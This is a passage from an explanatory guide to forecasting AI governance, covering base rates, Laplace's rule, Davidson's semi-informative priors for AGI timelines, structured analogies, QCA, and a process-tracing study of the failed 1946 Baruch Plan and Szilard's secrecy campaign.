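This estimate is as uncertain as the share. A single event in 317 years is compatible with yearly rates from below 0.01% to about 1.8%, so the 95% interval for the ten-year chance runs from about 0.1% to 16%. For agreements with working verification, the record contains no events. If the true rate were 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in 317 years would be only 4%. The ten-year chance is therefore probably below 10%, but we can't tell from the record how far below.

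The estimate also depends on which years the forecaster counts. Motor vehicles account for 43% of the total, although states apparently never had much reason to limit them. Another 48 years come from biotechnology after 1972, when states had already signed the convention and could no longer sign a first agreement. Excluding both sets of years leaves 134 and raises the ten-year estimate from 3% to 7%.

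The share of past cases that ended a certain way can be used to forecast how a new case will end, provided that the past cases have all ended and lasted about as long as the new one is likely to. For example, railway projects finish, so a forecaster can use the share that went over budget. As with the invented treaty record, a rate per negotiation suits a question about talks that have begun, and a yearly rate suits a question with a deadline, especially if some past cases lasted much longer than others.

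States could still agree to limit drones or cyber weapons, so none of the four "failures" in the dead zone is final. Counting them as failures makes the share of successes too low. Dropping them is worse, because it leaves one success in one case, from which Laplace's rule gives 67%. The yearly rate avoids this problem because it includes drones only as 14 years without an agreement, which requires no assumption about what happens next.

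Unfinished negotiations distort a rate per negotiation in the same way. Hopeless negotiations can drag on for years, so a coder who leaves out the unfinished ones will make success look too common. One remedy is to decide beforehand to count a negotiation as failed if it has produced no signed agreement after, say, five years.

The larger problem with counting negotiations is finding them all. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, all of which failed. If the coder adds the successful negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, there is one success in four, and Laplace's rule gives 33%. Finding five more failed rounds on other technologies would lower this to 18%. Missing cases distort a yearly rate less, because signed agreements are easier to find than abandoned proposals.

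A forecaster can also multiply the chance that talks begin by the share of talks that succeed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that formal talks on AI begin early enough to finish before 2037, and that 15% of such talks succeed, as in the invented treaty record. The chance of an agreement before 2037 is then 0.40 × 0.15, or 6%. Keeping the two numbers separate makes the forecast easier to revise, since news that talks have started changes only the first.

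A yearly rate treats an agreement as equally likely every year, but arms control agreements are more likely when relations between states are good. Good and bad years also affect several technologies at once. For the treaty question, about 3% is still a better starting point than 14% or 29%, because it accounts for the deadline.

### A yearly chance that falls with each failure

Forecasters of AI trajectories face a harder version of the problem because nobody has built AGI, so the record contains only failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) proposed a way to estimate the chances of AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely someone should think AGI is if they knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not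 yet produced AGI, but knew nothing about how close researchers were.

One could treat each year as a trial and apply Laplace's rule. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this approach because, applied in 1956, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Using months instead of years as trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed.

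The same mistake is easier to see with buildings. Someone who applies Laplace's rule to a month-old building will expect it to stand for about another month. A better estimate starts from how long buildings usually last, and seeing the building stand for one more month would barely change it.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a starting chance based on reference classes. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, a starting belief that uses some outside evidence but ignores the details of AI research. If the starting chance is 1 in N, then after n failed years:

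chance in the next year = 1 / (N + n / v)

The number v represents how firmly the forecaster holds the starting belief. A smaller v makes the estimate fall faster with each failure. Davidson usually set v to 1, which gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years.

With a start of 1 in 300 and 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2025, the chance for the next year is 1 / (300 + 70), or 1 in 370. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1 in 371, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is:

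(369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379) = 369/379 = 97.4%

That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. The starting chance affects this estimate much more than the failures do. Seventy failures lowered the yearly chance by only about a fifth, because someone who starts at 1 in 300 expects a long run of failures. Someone who starts at 1 in 2 would have dropped to 1 in 72 after the same failures.

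To get the starting chance from a reference class, the forecaster estimates what share of similar projects succeed within some period. If a quarter succeed within a century, the starting chance is about 1 in 300. Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
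| Technologies with a large impact that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The best data concern mathematical conjectures, which probably have the least in common with AGI. For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. That median alone would imply a starting probability of about 1 in 76, but Davidson lowered his cautious estimate because the list includes only efforts that succeeded. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

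A starting probability of 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, while 1 in 1,000 gave 1.5% and 1 in 100 gave 9%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson also had to choose when to start counting failures. He chose 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College conference that most people treat as the birth of AI research. Someone could argue for an earlier start, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally cuts the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%, but little research took place in most of those years. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, the years before 1956 counted as only 168 trials, and the estimate rose to 2.9%.

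The same reasoning suggests that a year of AI research today should count for more than a year in the 1960s. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far. He estimated from the number of papers published that the field was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by about 4% a year. This meant more trials each year, which raised the estimate for 2036 to 8%. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system raised it to 15%, partly because he gave weight to a later starting date.

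Davidson combined the three definitions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Cautious choices throughout gave 1%, and aggressive ones gave 18%. These limits reflect his judgement about which inputs are reasonable, so they aren't a 95% interval.

He also calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI. Most of that fall comes from losing five of the sixteen years, which alone would lower the estimate to about 5.5%. The rest comes from treating those five years without AGI as further evidence that AGI is hard.

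### Objections to the prior, and the years since

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the whole approach useless. The objection has some merit because nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that could have either succeeded or failed. Davidson replies to this sort of criticism that the trials are a convenient way to build a curve of probabilities over time. He argues that other ways of building it give similar answers if the forecaster chooses the inputs similarly.

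He tested one alternative, in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25% and assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success in the first few years becomes nearly impossible in this version, which shifts probability to later years. Knowing that several achievements were still missing would lower the estimate.

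Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, noted that the prior should work equally well for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This is a useful check because a method that gives each of ten such technologies a sizeable chance of arriving this decade predicts several revolutions per decade, far more than have occurred. Davidson used this argument to set the upper limits in the second row of his table.

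His main reservation was that the method ignores how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is approaching. In 2021 he thought this made his forecasts for the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 the same omission may make near-term forecasts too low. No system clearly meets his definition yet, so the formula counts each year since his report only as a failure, and the yearly chance falls from 1 in 364 in 2020 to 1 in 370 in 2026. Over the same period, AI systems became far more capable, and their progress sped up on several measures.

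Davidson gives the example of an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. Nobody would forecast that date from the history of telephones. AI has no announced date, but it now has years of measured progress on many tests, so the 2.6% deserves much less weight than it did when such evidence was scarce. The figure is still useful as a written starting point that the forecaster can adjust for current evidence.

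### Asking experts for analogies

When nobody has compiled a list of cases and there isn't time to build one, experts usually use an analogy, and they tend to stop at the first one that fits what they already think. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

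Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to make experts search more widely for similar cases, described in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the target, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the administrator's list. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, and Green and Armstrong's rule was to take the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

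One of their experts considered a hostile bid for a telephone company and listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome "succeeded at, or close to," the price first offered, so that outcome became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and threw out eight responses from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, so guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

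Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but two conflicts account for about three-quarters of the total improvement. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the dispute over the dam and from 18% to 57% in a dispute over athletes' pay. Across the other six conflicts, the average gain was less than five percentage points.

The experts were not assigned to the two methods at random. Fewer agreed to use analogies because it took more effort, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Green and Armstrong also moved 44 forecasts into the unaided group because the experts had tried to think of analogies and found none. They say these forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so moving them did not inflate the benefit of analogies.

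The fixed rule's predictions were right 46% of the time, compared with 42% for the predictions the experts made themselves after listing their analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45%. Working with colleagues did not improve accuracy, and experts with at least five years' experience managing conflicts did slightly worse than the others.

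### What the 60% figure shows

In the most quoted result, experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one made forecasts that were 60% accurate, compared with 39% for the rest. The abstract of the journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), repeats the 60% figure alongside the two main results.

The 60% figure rests on 23 forecasts spread over eight conflicts. If 14 of the 23 were right, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to nearly 80%, which includes the 46% for structured analogies as a whole. Green and Armstrong also compared experts by years of experience, familiarity with similar conflicts, number of analogies and direct experience of those analogies. The 60% combines the two comparisons with the best results. Dividing a small sample in enough ways is likely to produce a group that did well by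 chance, though the part of the result about direct experience is more credible because Green and Armstrong had expected it to help.

It is also unclear what would cause the difference. Experts who can recall two cases may know more about the subject, or may think harder. If so, making another expert add a weak second analogy might not improve the forecast. A forecaster can reasonably use the figure to choose experts, but shouldn't expect 60% accuracy from a new panel.

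Evidence from other settings was mixed. Green and Armstrong cite an experiment in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. In a study of sales promotions, however, a formal method for using past cases did no better than an experienced buyer. Green and Armstrong called for tests on more situations, since eight conflicts can't show where the procedure works.

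For the treaty question, the procedure needs one more step, because it picks a single outcome and the forecaster wants a probability. Suppose six experts each choose their closest analogy from four possible outcomes. Three analogies point to no agreement, two to a declaration without legal force, one to a treaty without inspections and none to a treaty with them. Laplace's rule extends to several outcomes by adding one imaginary case for each:

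probability of an outcome = (analogies pointing to it + 1) / (all analogies + number of outcomes)

An inspected treaty gets a probability of (0 + 1) / (6 + 4), or 10%. But if three of the experts chose the Baruch Plan, the panel has supplied only four different cases. The administrator should count that plan once, even if this makes the experts seem to agree less.

### Several conditions at once

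Each estimate so far has used one group of cases, but a forecaster may also want to know which combinations of conditions lead to agreements. *Qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, does this by sorting cases into a *truth table*. Each row is one combination of yes-or-no conditions, and the researcher counts how often the outcome occurred among the cases in that row.

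The table below illustrates the method with the arms control episodes. It uses the two coded variables and adds a third condition, whether states had an evident reason to want a limit. Early firearms, hypersonic vehicles and motor vehicles count as "no" on that condition. To keep the example small, the table leaves out the 16 episodes that were both distinguishable and integrated, most of which involved conventional weapons.

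| Distinguishable | Niche | Reason to limit | Episodes | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2: rockets from 1970, space technology until 1970 | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4: nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology until 1953, rockets until 1970 | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2: early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 4: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | 1 |
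| No | No | No | 1: motor vehicles | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |

The researcher sets a cut-off for the share of cases in a row that must have the outcome. With a cut-off of 75%, the top two rows pass. They differ only in whether the technology was distinguishable. Since that condition makes no difference here, the researcher can drop it and say more simply that states reached agreements on niche technologies that they had a reason to limit. They did so in five of the six episodes that fit this description, and those five make up all but one of the agreements in the table.

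The result describes a combination of conditions, which an average does not. A technology being niche was not enough to produce an agreement when states had no reason to want a limit, and states that had a reason seldom reached an agreement when the technology was integrated. QCA can also find several routes to the same outcome, which a single percentage would not show.

But the result is sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from 75% to 80% excludes the second row, since three in four is no longer enough. The conclusion then becomes that a technology must also be distinguishable, and it covers only two of the six agreements. Researchers using QCA should choose the cut-off before seeing the table and report the results at nearby values.

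The earlier objection about circular codes also applies to the third condition, since a coder may conclude that states had no reason to limit a weapon just because they never tried to. Military assessments of what each side stood to lose from an arms race would be safer evidence.

No episode was distinguishable, niche and without a reason for limits, so that row of the table is empty, and the researcher must either leave it out or guess what would have happened. Each added condition creates more empty rows, and most of the table for the six attempts at self-governance would be empty. If each attempt had its own row, every occupied row would have a success rate of 0% or 100%, even if coin tosses had decided the outcomes.

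For an AI treaty, the relevant row is "no, no, yes", with one agreement in four episodes. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 33%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 72%. Removing motor vehicles made the comparison more relevant but widened an already very wide interval. Like the earlier share, the 33% estimate ignores the ten-year deadline.

### Why regression fails with few cases

Researchers with plenty of data normally use regression, which estimates how much each variable changes the outcome while holding the others constant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual form is *logistic regression*, in which each variable multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Goldstone and colleagues used it to model political instability, with 117 onsets for four variables, or about 29 per variable.

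A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable, though statisticians disagree about the exact number. In the truth table, the rarer outcome is agreement, which occurred in only six of the 13 episodes, too few for even one variable by this rule.

States reached agreements in six of the ten episodes where they had a reason to want limits, and in none of the three where they did not. The odds are 6 to 4 in the first group and 0 to 3 in the second, so the odds ratio is infinite, a problem statisticians call *separation*. Some software will report a very large effect without making clear that the true estimate has no upper limit.

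A standard fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts. The odds ratio becomes (6.5/4.5) / (0.5/3.5), or about 10. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 250, so the data are compatible with a reason for limits lowering the odds of an agreement or multiplying them by as much as 250. If the six agreements had fallen at random among the 13 episodes, there would have been a 12% chance that none fell in the three episodes without a reason for limits.

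Other fixes pull every estimated effect towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This prevents absurd results, but with 13 cases the answer depends mostly on how strong the pull is, just as Laplace's estimate depends on the imaginary cases it adds.

With so few cases, a forecaster can compare shares across one or two conditions chosen in advance and check how much the comparison changes when any single case is left out. Counting can also identify cases that break the pattern, such as rockets before 1970, but it can't explain why the 1964 talks failed even though rockets were niche and worth limiting.

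## Building a forecast from a detailed case narrative

A case narrative can supply the explanation that a count lacks, as the dispute over inspecting launch sites does for the 1964 missile talks. To forecast from a narrative, the forecaster has to turn it into a claim about AI that could prove wrong, which takes six steps:

1. Ask the same questions of each case.
2. List rival explanations of how it ended.
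3. Test them against evidence on the steps between cause and outcome.
4. Restate the best-supported explanation as a conditional claim: if these conditions hold, this outcome is likely.
5. Check which of the conditions hold for AI.
6. Name signs, with dates, that would support or undermine the forecast.

### The same questions for every case

In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett describe a method called *structured, focused comparison*. It is structured because the researcher writes a list of general questions and answers all of them for every case. It is focused because the questions cover only the parts of each case that bear on the research problem.

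For the treaty question, a researcher might ask who was ahead in the technology and by how much, and what each side had to reveal or give up and in what order. The researcher might also ask what each government expected to happen without an agreement and who at home could block one. AI Impacts uses a shorter list of questions for past efforts to prevent new dangers: how well the effort fits the class, whether it succeeded and, if not, how it failed.

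A written list of questions stops the researcher from attributing one failure to inspections and another to personalities just because historians happened to stress those things. The answers can run to a paragraph, so they keep detail that a codebook would discard, but they are harder for others to check.

### Four tests of an explanation

If an explanation is right, the events it describes should have left traces in letters, minutes and budgets. Process tracing means looking for those traces. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, which differ in how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if a rival explanation is true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*.

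| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if a rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence fits one explanation slightly better than another, so it is only weak support. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were right. Failing the test greatly weakens the explanation, while passing only keeps it in contention. Smoking-gun evidence is hard to account for in any other way, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, but it rarely survives, so its absence means little. Doubly decisive evidence would confirm one explanation and rule out the other, but historians seldom have any.

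The forecaster multiplies an explanation's odds by the ratio. Suppose the explanation starts at a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If it fails the hoop test in the table, the odds fall to 0.125 to 1, or a probability of 11%. If it passes, the probability rises only to 61%.

### The American offer of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the US and Soviet governments discussed international control and failed to agree on it.

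The most detailed proposal came in March 1946 from a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed that inspections alone could not prevent cheating. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own plants in stages and its bombs last. The committee also hoped that chemists could treat reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this turned out not to work.

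President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American offer. Baruch added an early survey of Soviet resources and swift punishment for violators, and removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters. The original plan had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer had directed the wartime work on the bomb.

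A few days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal. Under it, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed the plan. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

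### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the Soviets would not accept a lasting American advantage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that they had only two secrets to bargain with, how far their scientists had got and how much uranium the country had. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have abandoned the deal and kept both the information and its bombs.

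Baruch bears some of the blame for the plan's failure. If his changes sank a plan that the Soviets would otherwise have accepted, Soviet objections should concern the things he changed. The explanation only partly passes this hoop test. Gromyko did defend the veto, which Baruch wanted to abolish. But when *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, first attacked the plan in detail, it asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Acheson and Lilienthal's plan also allowed this, since it set no date for production to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the veto had little strategic value, because the only real answer to a serious violation would have been a threat of war.

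Inspection was an obstacle under either plan. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet atomic facilities were, and several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

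Secrecy made the Americans less willing to compromise. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, persuaded Truman in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last a long time. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Another, from January 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Leaders who expect to stay ahead have less reason to bargain away their lead. This explanation also passes a hoop test, because it requires that American officials wrongly expected a long monopoly, and they did. However, it accounts only for American reluctance.

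Domestic politics made the American terms stricter. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. Meanwhile, Congress was debating whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme. That dispute divided opinion on international control along the same lines and took up the time of scientists who might have improved the proposals.

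Under all of these explanations, a better offer might have succeeded. A rival explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan with real enforcement. Gromyko's counterproposal, which let each state punish its own violators, helps a forecaster choose between them. If Stalin would have accepted a fair plan, he might still have opened with a demand this extreme, say with a probability of 40%. If he would have refused every enforceable plan, such a proposal was very likely, say 90%. The likelihood ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, so someone who began at 50% should now think it 69% likely that Stalin would have refused any enforceable plan. Changing the 40% to 70% would lower that to 56%, so a forecaster should publish the guesses along with the result.

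Gromyko, who knew Stalin, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But he said this forty years later, about a policy he had helped to carry out. An order from Stalin to reject every form of inspection would strongly confirm his account. Not finding one would tell us little, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

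Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. In such cases, removing one obstacle may still leave success unlikely. Suppose four obstacles each had an independent 60% chance of blocking an agreement. The chance of getting past all four would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and removing one would raise it only to 6.4%. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that clearer and better informed policymaking would have rescued the talks. They think success required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength, fewer disputes over Europe and Asia, or a more accommodating Soviet leader.

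They also warn that the whole episode is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its ending. They recommend studying the informative moments within it instead of relying on the outcome. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, began as a hawk but adopted a cooperative plan in late 1945, after he realised that the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviets. His change of position is a small piece of evidence that leaders become more willing to share control of a technology when their lead gives them no leverage.

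### From 1946 to a forecast about AI

The next step is to write the mechanism as a claim that could apply to other cases. One such claim is that a state will refuse an agreement that exposes its own position while letting a rival that is clearly ahead keep its lead. Each explanation of the failure in 1946 leads to a different claim, and to a different forecast of whether the United States and China will sign a treaty before 2037 that caps AI training and requires inspections.

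| Main cause in 1946 | Does it apply to AI? | Forecast it supports | Sign to look for by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a lasting advantage | Yes, if a cap on training leaves the leader's existing models in use | No treaty while one side is clearly ahead | A published proposal that also limits existing models |
| Inspection | Unclear: inspectors may or may not need to see software and data | No treaty until a less intrusive method works, even if relations improve | A joint trial of such a method at a working data centre |
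| Secrecy | Less than in 1946, since more of the research is public | Better prospects than in 1946 | Either government makes a leading AI project secret (a bad sign) |
| Domestic politics | Probably, at least in the United States | Prospects that change with elections and appointments | The choice of negotiator, and any conditions that Congress sets |
| A leader who would refuse any terms | Unknown | No treaty until the leader or the leader's aims change | One side rejects a proposal with equal duties from the first day (a bad sign) |

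A treaty is unlikely soon in all of these forecasts, but they differ on what evidence should change a forecaster's mind. A forecaster who thinks inspection is the obstacle should watch whether engineers find better ways to do it, while one who thinks the obstacle is fear of a lasting advantage should watch the size of the gap between the rivals.

Later history partly tests that second claim. After the Moscow agreements of 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the reasons for the 1946 failure as a guide to the coming SALT II talks on strategic weapons. The superpowers signed SALT II in 1979, by which time they had reached rough parity. A forecaster who had concluded from the Baruch Plan that the superpowers will not agree while one is far ahead would have been right, unlike one who had concluded that they cannot agree at all. But by then each side could also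 watch the other's missile silos by satellite, so SALT II fits the inspection explanation as well.

Parity may also matter less with AI. Once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe don't see the strategic value of AI leveling off in this way, so two equal rivals might each still hope to pull ahead. They list other differences that make an agreement on AI harder: private firms lead the work, the technology already matters to the economy, and no disaster like Hiroshima has shown everyone the danger. Writing in 2021, they also thought a few differences made agreement easier: the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946, and the powers knew more about each other.

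A forecaster can turn this into a number by estimating how likely the conditions are, and then how likely a treaty is with and without them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two countries will be roughly level in time and will also have an inspection method that both trust. The forecaster gives a treaty a 25% chance if both conditions hold and a 1% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a treaty is then 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01, or about 6%. If 2028 ends without a trial of any inspection method, the forecaster might cut the 20% to 5%, which would lower the chance of a treaty to about 2%. These inputs are all judgements, but each is specific enough for someone else to dispute.

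### Szilard and the meaning of success

A narrative can also show that somebody has coded a case wrongly. The six-case study of self-governance counted Leo Szilard's secrecy campaign as one of its two most successful cases. Katja Grace's 72-page study of Szilard (2015) is much less favourable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises her finding as "at best limited or ambiguous success".

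The details explain the disagreement. Szilard had feared since 1933 that neutrons might set off a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a cable might follow if the scientists in New York agreed on any steps. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. It then published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

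By then German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to support Szilard and his friends. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and they also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. The main group they still lacked was the French.

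Joliot's team refused. Joliot believed in open science and needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. The team doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, or that papers passed around privately would stay out of Germany. As far as the team knew, the request came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible.

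MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, states that Joliot's next paper, on how many neutrons each fission releases, led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Physicists did eventually censor themselves fairly completely, but more than a year after Szilard's group first tried. In 1940 they withheld several discoveries, including that reactors could make plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but Grace doubts that this made much difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

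"Success" therefore covers at least three outcomes. In 1939 Szilard failed to get everyone to agree. In 1940 physicists did withhold important results. It is doubtful that their silence kept the bomb from Germany. A codebook should give each of these outcomes its own entry and date. If success means changing the final outcome, the self-governance study has only one clear success among its six cases, the Asilomar conference. Finding what successful cases have in common requires more than one.

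The narrative also refines one of that study's five factors, the support of scientists with strong reputations. A coder would probably mark this factor as present because Bohr and Fermi both cooperated. But Joliot's team, whose cooperation mattered most, didn't know how much support Szilard had, so those reputations did not help persuade it. For AI, the conditional claim would be that an agreement to withhold research fails if a group able to make the discovery doubts that others will comply. A forecaster could check this by looking at who signs such an agreement and whether any leading laboratory stays out.

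### Arguments over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorted them into four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Many propose a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most also stress that the model would fit poorly.

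Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also largely software, which is hard to detect and changes quickly. Private firms develop AI, and experts disagree about its risks. If a policy worked because inspectors could measure uranium, these objections are a strong reason not to expect it to work for software.

Hatz accepts the differences but argues that analogies can still be useful. In the works she reviewed, nuclear history serves three purposes that don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology. First, it supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Second, it provides warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the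 Manhattan Project, and concludes that a leading AI laboratory could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work. Third, it makes bold proposals respectable, because governments once seriously discussed handing a whole technology to an international body.

These three purposes are good reasons to read nuclear history, but they are not equally useful for forecasting. Concepts help a forecaster list rival explanations. Warnings help more, because a warning with a stated reason is already a conditional claim, and a difference between the technologies can produce a forecast. For example, if nuclear inspection depended on radioactive material, chips will be harder to find. The 1946 proposals show that governments may discuss radical controls after a shock, but they are poor evidence that governments will adopt such controls, since they did not adopt those proposals.

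Hatz's selection of works may also make the analogy look more useful than it is. She left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory closely, and works that make no recommendations for AI. The 43 she included therefore leave out anyone who dismissed the analogy briefly and recommended nothing, although she does describe the critics' objections. She also finds that earlier studies mostly compared AI with the 1940s, while recent ones more often use later treaties and regulators. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it, which would be a problem for anyone using a single precedent.

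### Comparing AI with several technologies

Forecasters can depend less on a single analogy by asking the same questions about several technologies. Vermeer (2024) does this for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study. He asks what resources each technology takes to develop, whether its uses are mainly public or private, how serious its risks are, and whether people agree about those risks. He also asks whether it has physical parts that governments can control, whether it can foster a community with shared interests, and whether public or private governance suits it better.

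Vermeer concludes that if AI poses serious and broad risks, needs substantial resources and depends on controllable hardware, it may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. If its risks are minimal, it may suit a model like the internet's. If AI is easy to obtain but could do great harm, genetic engineering may be a better model, and Vermeer urges caution about copying the rules for encryption.

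The same AI capability could move between these groups, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs, which weakens the physical control that made the nuclear comparison apt. A forecaster could therefore expect nuclear-style controls to be feasible for the newest models but harder to apply to each generation as it ages. However, Vermeer writes about which governance would suit AI, and governments often fail to adopt suitable governance. His comparison also covers only four technologies on about seven questions, so it has Lijphart's problem of too many variables for too few cases.

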